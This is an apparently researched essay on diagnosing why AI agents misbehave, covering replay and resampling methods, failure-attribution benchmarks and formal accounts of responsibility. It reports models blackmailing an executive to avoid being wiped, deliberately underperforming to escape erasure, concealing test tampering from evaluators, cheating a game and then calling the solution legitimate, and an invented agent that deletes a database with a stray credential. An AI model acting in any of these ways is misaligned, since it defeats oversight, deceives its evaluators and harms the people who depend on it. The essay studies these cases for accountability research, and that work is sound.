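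The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its stream of random numbers, so the restored copies met different tool failures from the live run. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the live run. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because all five copies of each state were wrong in the same way.

None of these differences changed the final grade, since the script retried each failed call until it worked. With an agent that uses a language model, such differences may change the outcome. Suppose a temporary fault in an outside service caused the credential error in the invented case. If the snapshot leaves out the fault, the engineers could run 200 replays from before step 1 in which the agent never meets the error, and they would underestimate the deletion rate.

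How exact a replay must be depends on the test. A counterfactual that keeps the original randomness needs the exact position in the random stream. Resampling uses fresh draws, so the restored environment only needs to match the original's average behavior, including the kinds and rates of tool failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should measure how closely the replay matches the original in either case. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

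The model's output can also differ between replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and the outputs differed in all four comparisons. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Shah explains that computers round numbers as they calculate, and that on a shared server the rounding can vary with how many requests the server processes together. That variation can be enough to change a token.

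Runs with tools that alter the world are even harder to replay. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave real side effects out of scope. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) mentions hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on what engineers can reconstruct from a text log. Engineers can't repeatedly delete a company's live database, so they need a copy of it and a stand-in for the cloud service that holds it, and in a real incident they may have neither.

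### Finding the step by reading the log

Without a snapshot, investigators can still use a language model to try to identify the step in the log that went wrong. The standard test of this is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the agent and step at fault. That year, the best models identified the exact step in only about 14% of cases.

Models have since become much better at attributing failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a best result of 52.4% on the benchmark's shorter logs, which average 9 steps, and 39.3% on the longer ones, which average 29. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.7% on the whole set when a model first mapped which steps used the results of which others. The same models got between 15% and 38% when they only read the log,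 depending on how much of it they saw at a time.

Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replay a successful run up to some point, insert one error and let the run continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they keep the result only if the run now fails, so they know which step caused the failure without an annotator's opinion. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues found that plain reading identified the exact step in 64% to 72% of cases, while their method reached 80.3%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models already get nearly all of them right. Scores may be higher partly because an inserted error could be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

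A high score can also come from a pattern in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif found that always choosing the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they studied. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance.

Agreeing on the step also doesn't guarantee a repair. In the experiments of Canale and Soulis, GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, but it ranked eighth of 13 at saving the run. Reading the log is a quick way to choose which steps to test, but it can mislead. In the invented run, anyone who relied on the last-step rule would blame the delete command, even though redrawing that step 200 times made no difference.

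## What have such tests shown about why agents act?

The invented coding agent became committed to deletion at step 2, when it decided to use another key, but finding that step does not explain why the agent took it. Suppose the agent's plan reads "this repair is urgent, so I will use the other key". If urgency influenced the decision, the agent should use that key less often once the engineers remove the urgency. If it would have used the key anyway, the urgency made no difference. Researchers have tested real models' stated reasons in this way and found that they are often a poor guide to what affected the models' behavior.

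### Does self-preservation explain blackmail?

In a well-known 2025 test scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at five o'clock and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether such sentences matter. They used four reasoning models, which write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and collected 20 chains from each model that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times from there, and did the same for every other sentence. Another model sorted the final responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The *importance* of a sentence *S<sub>i</sub>*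 is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

*p*(*A*) gives the shares of the six categories when the chain keeps the sentence. The other distribution gives their shares when the model replaces it with a sentence *T<sub>i</sub>* that has a different meaning. The KL divergence between the two is zero if they are identical. If there were only two outcomes and blackmail had a 50% share with the sentence, the divergence would be about 0.002 (using natural logarithms) if its share without the sentence were 47%, and about 0.08 if it were 30%.

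If a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea two lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it came back, and called the number of removals needed before it stopped returning the idea's *resilience*. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

Self-preservation was the easiest kind of idea to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals. Its importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences stating plans, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair. This difference appeared only in the second calculation. In the first, where removed ideas could return, all kinds of sentences had roughly the same importance.

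Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are closer to rationalisations than to causes. But they removed these sentences only from the model's reasoning and left the emails announcing the wipe in the prompt, so the threat may have influenced the plan without the model mentioning it. Testing the threat itself would require changing the emails. Macar and colleagues accept that their result isn't definitive, because what happens inside a model may not match what it writes. A model that plans to send a threatening email has also nearly decided to send it, so we can learn from the importance of planning sentences when the model committed itself, but little about why.

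### Why hand-written edits mislead

Researchers had earlier tested models' reasoning by inserting their own sentences into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with a more careful method. They used both to test whether thoughts such as doubt or concern about consequences would stop a model from blackmailing or whistleblowing. The sentences they inserted were written by hand, or taken from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the more careful method, they resampled the model at the same point in its reasoning and selected sentences it had produced itself that had the intended meaning.

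The foreign sentences barely changed the model's final action, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the harmful behaviour. Models often ignored the foreign text or soon overrode it. In the blackmail scenario, hand-written sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. The two kinds changed the model's immediate plan about equally often (65% and 67%), so many of the changes from hand-written sentences presumably did not last.

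The engineers typed the first words of a request for permission into the invented agent's output, so their test could not show whether the agent would ever have started to ask by itself. If the agent had deleted those words, that would also have been hard to interpret, because it might only have been discarding text that did not fit its reasoning. Resampling helps with both problems because it uses only sentences that the agent can produce from that state. It is also informative if the agent expresses no doubt in a thousand samples.

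### Influences that a model does not mention

A model's chain of thought can also leave out something that did affect its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint and the first part of that chain, and had it complete the rest 100 times.

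The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. The word is a common sign that the model is reconsidering. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. The hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check.

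They found something similar when a model screened job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a particular ethnicity and gender. On average, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for about 78% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men, though models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason. That estimate comes from a regression, not resampling, and the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

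If an impatient tone in the company's instructions made the coding agent slightly more permissive at every step, its log might contain no false statements and no single sentence that explained the outcome. An investigator would have to rerun the task with a calmer tone to find the cause.

### What made a model warn investors

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues changed the situation instead of the reasoning. They study how to tell whether a suspicious action came from bad intent or from something innocent, such as confusion. They first called this work "model incrimination" and later "model forensics".

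In one of their scenarios, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, has to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. Among the company's files it finds a legal review, which reveals that the main client uses the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The model disclosed the problem to the investors in 65% of runs. Singh and colleagues then changed one part of the scenario at a time:

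| Change to the scenario | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| The legal review rules out any risk to investors | 54% |
| No mention that the workflow is automated | 51% |
| The client watches vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | about 3% |
| The legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |

Removing the ethical problem had about three times the effect of any other single change to the model's possible motives. But the model still disclosed in a third of runs without the ethical problem, so it had other reasons.

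The recipient mattered even more. Given the same facts about surveillance, the model disclosed them in 88% of emails to the board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company considering a takeover, but in 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that the model mainly wanted to protect people who were about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts. A model trying to hold the company to account should have told the reporter and the regulator more often. The model may instead have been following conventions about what belongs in each kind of email. For example, people do not usually discuss their clients with a landlord.

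When the model had to justify each change to the email, it cited investor protection and legal compliance in nearly every run with disclosure, and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet in the experiments, removing the ethical content made the most difference. When Singh and colleagues had the model rank its motives after a run, it most often ranked human rights first, which fits the experiments better. So how often a model mentions a reason is a poor measure of how much that reason affects its behavior, though a forced ranking may be a better one.

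### Consistency with something the model never did

Singh and colleagues also gave DeepSeek R1 an easy mathematics test and a note supposedly written by a previous instance of the same model. According to the note, that instance had replaced hard questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers later asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs.

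R1 was partly being loyal to earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up, although opposition to weapons seems the more obvious motive. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead and gave the same reason, the rate fell to 7.4%, a far larger drop than in the other models. With the original note, R1's reasoning often included the idea that it was the same model as the note's author and so ought to act consistently with it. When the researchers kept resampling to remove such sentences, the rate fell to 33.0%. The loyalty also depended on wording, and R1 deceived much less often once they deleted the line "I hope you understand why I did this."

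In another scenario, which led to a dispute, a model taking an arithmetic test reads that if it scores above 50%, its developers will not deploy it and will erase its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models thought their users wanted a low score. When they made the users' wishes clearer without telling the models to do well, the rates fell to 4.2% and zero. They concluded that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour.

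In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 disagreed. In those tests, o3 also underperformed under prompts that did not mention deployment, by 10.6 percentage points in one case. It did not underperform when a high score had an unrelated consequence, such as a spreadsheet update. Singh's team agreed that these results answered their objection to the earlier tests, and that their sentence about o3 had been too strong. They still defended their method, because they had designed the edits to target confusion in R1 and then applied them to o3 once, without searching for an edit that worked. The critic replied that some combination of edits will make almost any misbehaviour disappear.

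The critic's worry is justified even for well-chosen edits. If a man steals only unlocked bicycles, locking them stops the thefts, but this does not show that the missing locks confused him about who owned the bicycles. Likewise, o3 might have underperformed only when the instruction was ambiguous and still have done so to avoid the penalty.

*Model Incrimination*, the version of this research for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers six scenarios and relies on agreement between independent experiments, since nobody knows the true motives. It concludes that the model Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer less effort. The researchers found no sign that the model believes it is defying its user, but they could not rule out other explanations for the lack of evidence.

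The original post shows how unhelpful it can be to ask an agent about its own actions. In a game that required finding a secret number, Kimi K2 Thinking often read the file that contained the answer. Asked afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When the same kind of run was described to it as something that had happened, it never said yes.

### Explaining thousands of unexpected behaviours

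These investigations took a lot of human work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated them in *Would this change your answer?* with CHIVE, a system they developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme. CHIVE samples 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

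In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 had to explain a short program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min". After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

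Karvonen and colleagues used such results to evaluate three tools that read a model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, and translate them into words or labelled features. They gave another model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when they examined one tool's output for edits that did change the behaviour, it stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

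In their blog post on the results, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used such tools in its safety reports to support statements like "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They point out that such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the bypass illegitimate, and that reading activations provides limited evidence of this. They add that most of their cases were simple mistakes or odd stylistic choices, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour.

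Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at judging whether they would have answered differently without a planted hint, although their training had included no such hints. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker and mixed results. A model could succeed at the prediction task without introspection, by learning which kinds of edits tend to matter.

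An explanation can help predict behavior even if it does not describe what caused that behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people and language models predict how a model would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. Both did better after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. For the language models, explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it, even though the later explanations could not have caused the answer. An agent's account of why it deleted a database could help engineers predict what it will do next without being a reliable record of what caused the deletion.

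### Do the models respond to reasons?

Kimi K2.5 seems to be at least somewhat reasons-responsive. It was less likely to disclose when there was less to disclose or when the reader had less at stake, and one of the factors that mattered most was moral. Its behavior is much closer to that of the invented steady agent than to that of the erratic one. But if the model cared mainly about the people under surveillance, it is odd that it told a regulator so rarely. The evidence also comes from one model in one scenario, whereas Fischer and Ravizza ask for an intelligible pattern across many reasons.

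Renaming two inputs cut Gemma's error rate from 87% to 3%, a larger effect than any single change to the motives in the funding scenario. But the new names gave Gemma no new reason to believe anything about the range, because the function still did the same thing. A large change in behaviour is therefore evidence of reasons-responsiveness only if the edit changed a reason. R1's loyalty is harder to classify. Consistency with one's past conduct can be a reason, but not a very good one for deceiving an evaluator, and it is strange that the loyalty depended so much on one friendly sentence.

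Conversely, a model can respond to a reason it never mentions. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, so a model that gives it weight is not irrational, even if its stated reasoning is misleading about how it reached its answer. Requiring agents to state their reasons accurately before counting them as responsive to those reasons would also exclude many people.

### How far can an edit isolate one reason?

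An edit often changes more than the researcher intended. To test whether Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at the number game because it thought it was being evaluated, Singh and colleagues presented the task as a casual game. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the new framing also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Without that side effect, cheating might have fallen further.

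An edit can also fail to change what the model believes. In the arithmetic test, the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, and in many of those it acknowledged the sentence but argued for underperforming anyway.

The third difficulty is that one reason can substitute for another. Moving the funding company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure by only 6 percentage points in the original scenario. After the researchers removed the ethical and legal triggers and a sign that the company had misled investors, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. So a reason may have influenced the agent even if removing it has little effect, because other reasons can lead to the same act. This is a bit like Frankfurt's Black, who would have produced the same act in another way.

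The steady agent deleted the database almost as often with an invented note about old log files on the storage volume as with no note, so the strong effect of the note about the only copy of customer data must come mostly from its content. But that note might also suggest that somebody is watching the volume closely. To separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the data's importance, the engineers could add a note saying that staff monitor the volume but that it contains only test data.

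### From staged scenarios to real use

Researchers designed the situations in most of these experiments to produce trouble. In the blackmail scenario, the assistant faces a deadline, only one person can stop the wipe, and the assistant has compromising information about that person. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes such experiments as "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". Anthropic (2026) also set out to find failures under controlled conditions when it ran newer simulations on models from six companies. The rates found in these experiments do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work.

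The models may also interpret the situation differently from the researchers. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often interpreted tests as puzzles that called for an unconventional solution, or as simulations in which its actions had no consequences. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of which environmental factors lead models to misbehave, reports that one test showed a high rate of apparent misconduct because many models had not read all the documents. For most models, though, the study's results changed little when the researchers left out the four most ambiguous tests.

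Suspecting a test doesn't always change what a model does. In the funding scenario, Kimi K2.5 disclosed at nearly the same rate whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test. But a model may have suspicions that it does not write down. OpenAI also warns that if a model behaves well in tests mainly because of what it believes they reward, it is unclear what it will do in deployment, where it may wrongly conclude that nobody is watching.

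CHIVE avoids some of this by starting from real conversations, but only about 9% of its usual material comes from sessions in which a model acts as an agent. Continuing real coding sessions, as Lim and Neo did, comes closer to the case of the deleted database. Replaying the company's own incident is closer still, because the replay starts from the situation the agent faced. Engineers would still have to check the replay for signs that it isn't real, such as a wrong date or a cloud service that responds too quickly, since an agent that notices them may leave intact a database that it would have deleted in real use.

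## How is responsibility divided when several steps, agents or people could have prevented the harm?

A replay can show that the hypothetical agent would usually not have deleted the database, but other parties could also have prevented the deletion. A developer trained the model, a company gave it access, and an engineer left a credential where the agent could find it. Logicians and computer scientists have devised several methods for dividing responsibility in such cases, and these can divide it very differently for the same deletion.

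### A strategy that works whatever the others do

Formal work on groups often starts from the principle of alternative possibilities and defines "could have done otherwise" precisely. A party (a person, company or machine) is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) applies this definition to the launch of American nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because the President could have withheld the order and either officer could have refused to turn their key.

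Now suppose that an enemy has attacked and the President orders no retaliation. Nobody is counterfactually responsible for the lack of a strike. The President could have given the order but could not have guaranteed that both officers would obey, and the officers could do nothing without it. The result is the same if the President gives the order and one officer refuses, since each officer needed the other. Outcomes for which no single party is responsible form a *responsibility gap*. (Philosophers also use the phrase for harms caused by learning machines that may lack moral agency, which is a different problem.)

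For decisions with two possible outcomes, Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no responsibility gap only if, however events unfold, there is a point at which one party could have secured either outcome. In one of their examples, a dean who can decide a matter alone hands it to a committee of three. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, but its members are not, because no member's vote alone can guarantee an outcome. Similarly, if a company required a human to approve every deletion, the approver would be responsible for each one because they could have refused it. This would close the gap for deletions but could also create what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator.

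To be responsible, a party must also have known which strategy would have prevented the harm. Suppose Alice holds out a long and a short straw, and Bob picks the short one. He could have picked the long one, but we would not hold him responsible because he didn't know which it was.

Not everyone who has written about alternatives would accept the definition. Under it, Jones in Frankfurt's example is not responsible, because Black would have stepped in and Jones therefore had no strategy for avoiding the act. Naumov and Tao attribute the underlying principle to Frankfurt, but he stated it in order to reject it.

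### Responsible for nobody being responsible

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) look for ways to shrink the gap. In their example, two factories each have 20 kg of pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. If the factories decide at the same time whether to dump it, neither can save the fish alone, so nobody is responsible if the fish die. If factory B instead decides second, it knows what factory A has done. When A holds back and B dumps its pollutant, B is responsible because at that point it could have saved the fish. Right-of-way rules on roads work similarly, by setting which driver has to decide based on what the other does.

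If A dumps its pollutant, there is still a gap, but A could have avoided it. Had A held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their death. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A *second-order* responsible, meaning that A is responsible for nobody being responsible. Their everyday example is a conference paper that never gets a review. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one, and the chair is second-order responsible for assigning nobody. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a substitute, there is a second-order gap, which may in turn be somebody's fault. Jiang and Naumov prove that this regress ends if the harm was avoidable and *n* parties each act once, in a known order. Somebody is then responsible at order *n* or lower.

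One could instead hold responsible the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm together. Jiang and Naumov object that this spreads responsibility among the members and encourages each to blame the others.

### When two causes would each have been enough

The officer who refused to turn her key shows how demanding the strategic definition is. Her colleague did turn his, so the missiles would have launched if she had turned hers. The *but-for test*, which lawyers use for causation, is simpler. It depends only on whether the outcome would have happened without a given factor.

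*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains a well-known flaw in the but-for test. Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Removing only one of them would not have saved the forest, so according to the test neither caused the fire. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the test too.

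Halpern and Judea Pearl address this by applying the but-for test in a suitably adjusted situation. Their original version lets us suppose that the other cause was absent. If nobody had dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The definition then needs an extra condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause of the broken bottle.

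Halpern's simpler 2015 version lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but not change them. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. No facts we can hold fixed make the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause. In the forest fire example, holding facts fixed does not make the fire depend on the lightning alone, so the lightning and the match are a cause only together.

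This also fits Frankfurt's example. If we hold fixed that Black did not intervene, the act depends on Jones's decision, so that decision caused it and Black's readiness to intervene did not. The same goes for the dishonest manager's wrapper in the run where it passed the delete command on unchanged.

Which action counts as the cause depends on how finely we describe the events. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and our description records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, we cannot tell whose rock broke it. Similarly, if a log shows two credentials an agent could have used but not which one it used, we cannot identify the cause from the log. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and judges definitions by how useful they are.

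### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causation into a matter of degree. For each cause, they find the smallest number *k* of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Then

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Anything that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before any one supporter's vote decided the election, so each supporter has degree 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has degree 1. In the forest fire, the lightning and the match have degree 1/2 each, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gets the same figures with Halpern's newer definition.

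These numbers are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities either. Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) says the measure does match, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A lone voter in a 1–0 election and a supporter of the winner in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although the second might reasonably feel less responsible.

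### Sharing out a joint failure

If we want shares that add up, we can use the *Shapley value*. We imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each one raises the chance of harm on arrival. A contributor's share is the average over all orders. For *n* contributors forming the set *N*, contributor *i* gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

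where *v*(*S*) is the chance of harm when only the contributors in *S* have arrived.

Shah tested a program that estimates these shares, using a synthetic three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Both went wrong in the original run. The true total effect of 0.91 implies that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. With both redrawn, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. It rises to 0.3 if we keep one error, and to 1 if we keep both. Whichever error we keep first therefore adds 0.21, and the other adds 0.70. Each error comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets the average, 0.455, and the harmless third step gets nothing. The program, which uses random samples, estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. If we instead tested each error while keeping the other in place, each would seem to contribute 0.70, and their sum of 1.40 would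 exceed the total effect of 0.91.

To calculate Shapley values for people or companies, we have to decide what those not yet added to the group are doing. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assumes that they are doing their best to prevent the harm. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked. The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop, so its failure to brake made more difference.

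Averaging over every order is less natural for a team of AI agents, because each agent works on what earlier ones have written. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's contribution in such a team depends on the workflow.

### Three parties to the invented deletion

Suppose the invented agent had access to two credentials, either of which could delete the database. The company had stored one in the agent's settings, and an engineer who knew this later left the other in a project file. The agent used the engineer's credential, but without it would have used the company's just as often. Removing only one credential therefore leaves the deletion rate at 7%, while removing both lowers it to zero. The developer, who acted before the company and the engineer, could have trained the model to stop and ask, which would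 have cut the rate to 1% as long as at least one credential remained. All of these numbers are invented.

| Measure | Developer | Company | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a sure way to prevent the deletion | No | No | No |
| Second-order responsible | No | Yes | No |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0 | 1/2 or 1 |
| Shapley share of the 7% deletion rate | 4 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

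There is a responsibility gap because none of the three had a sure way to prevent the deletion. Training would have left a 1% risk, and removing one credential would have left the other in place. The company is second-order responsible, because if it had not stored its credential, the engineer would have had a sure way to protect the data. The gap closes if we count the AI agent as a fourth party and accept that not sending the command was a strategy it had.

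The degrees of responsibility depend on what happened in this particular run. Because training cuts the rate from 7% to 1%, it would have prevented at least six in seven of the deletions, and we can suppose that this was one of them. The deletion then depends directly on the developer's choice, so the developer's degree is 1. The engineer is in Suzy's position and the company is in Billy's, so the company's degree is 0. The engineer's degree is 1 if we may hold fixed that the agent did not use the company's credential. If we think it unrealistic that the agent would ignore that credential when it had no other, we have to imagine that the credential wasn't there instead, and the engineer's degree is 1/2.

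The Shapley shares don't depend on which credential the agent used. The engineer adds 1 percentage point if she arrives first, 7 if she arrives just after the developer, and nothing if the company has already arrived. Her average over the six possible orders is 1.5 points. The company's share is calculated the same way.

The company is thus the only party with second-order responsibility and the only one whose degree of responsibility is 0, yet it has the same Shapley value as the engineer. The results differ because second-order responsibility depends on who could have left somebody else in control, the degree depends on what produced this deletion, and the Shapley value depends on how much each party's conduct raised the risk.

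None of this settles who ought to have acted. We would judge the engineer very differently if the company's handbook forbade keeping credentials in project files than if it required it, but every entry in the table would stay the same. Jiang and Naumov do begin with a rule about which combinations of actions are unacceptable. But if the fish die only when both factories dump their pollutant, a rule that they must not both dump it does not specify which one has to hold back.

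Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, though they think moral judgements need both. Their *degree of blame* comes closer to a moral judgement. It is the degree of responsibility that someone should expect to have, given what they believe before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Similarly, an engineer who had no idea that an AI agent could read the project file has no blame for the deletion. A critic will say that she should have known. Chockler and Halpern allow us to use the beliefs she should have had, but we first have to decide what those are.

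People do not divide responsibility by a simple rule. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI system's developer to be a major cause of the harm, even though the developer was far removed from it. This led them to attribute less causality to the human user, but no less to the AI.

### When a language model is the judge

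Investigators already use language models to find the faulty step in a log, and may also want to use them to apportion blame. *Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten language models assign responsibility. The models read about pairs of people trying to lift a box together, then rated how much blame or credit each person deserved. The descriptions gave each person's strength, effort (the share of that strength they used) and force (strength multiplied by effort). The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of human participants and with seven simple theories of how people assign responsibility.

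The theory that best matched the human ratings combined how hard people tried with how much harder they could have tried. Most of the language models' ratings depended mainly on force, meaning how much each person actually contributed. The difference showed up mostly when the lift failed. Suppose a strong person who can lift 10 units uses 30% of their strength, while a weaker one who can lift 4 units uses 75%. Each exerts a force of 3, so together they fail to lift a box that weighs 8. Judged by force, they are equally to blame, although the strong person made less effort and could have lifted the box alone.

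*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), the same team's companion study of three models, found a similar pattern when the models assigned rewards. Larger models tended to agree more with people about failures, but most still based their judgments mainly on force. The ten models date from the era of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so current models may judge differently.

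A model that doesn't consider what each party could have prevented may put too much weight on an agent that sent a deletion command, and too little on a company that could have restricted the agent's access and did nothing. It may also confuse responsibility with blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests models on the two separately, because an excuse can reduce someone's blame while leaving them responsible. Before relying on a model's verdict, investigators could give it pairs of cases in which the parties did exactly the same things but differed in what they could have prevented, and see whether its answers change.

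## Can these tests justify blaming the agent itself?

An agent can have a large share of responsibility for a loss without being a fitting target of blame. Much modern work on blame starts from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. Strawson begins with the *reactive attitudes*, emotions such as resentment and gratitude that we feel in response to the good or ill will others show us. We resent an injury far more if someone caused it out of contempt than if they caused it by accident.

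He describes two kinds of reason not to resent someone. An *excuse* shows that the act did not express ill will, for instance because nobody could have foreseen the injury. An *exemption* shows that we cannot reasonably demand better from someone, as with a small child. We then take an "objective attitude" and see the person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Engineers normally take that attitude to a coding agent. Replays can provide evidence for or against an excuse, but they help much less in deciding whether AI agents are exempt, because that depends on what kind of thing an agent is.

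Philosophers also distinguish several senses of responsibility. Gary Watson calls an act *attributable* to someone if it comes from their values and so reveals something about them. Someone is *accountable* if others may make demands of them and treat them adversely if they fall short. David Shoemaker adds *answerability*, which concerns the person's judgments about what was worth doing.

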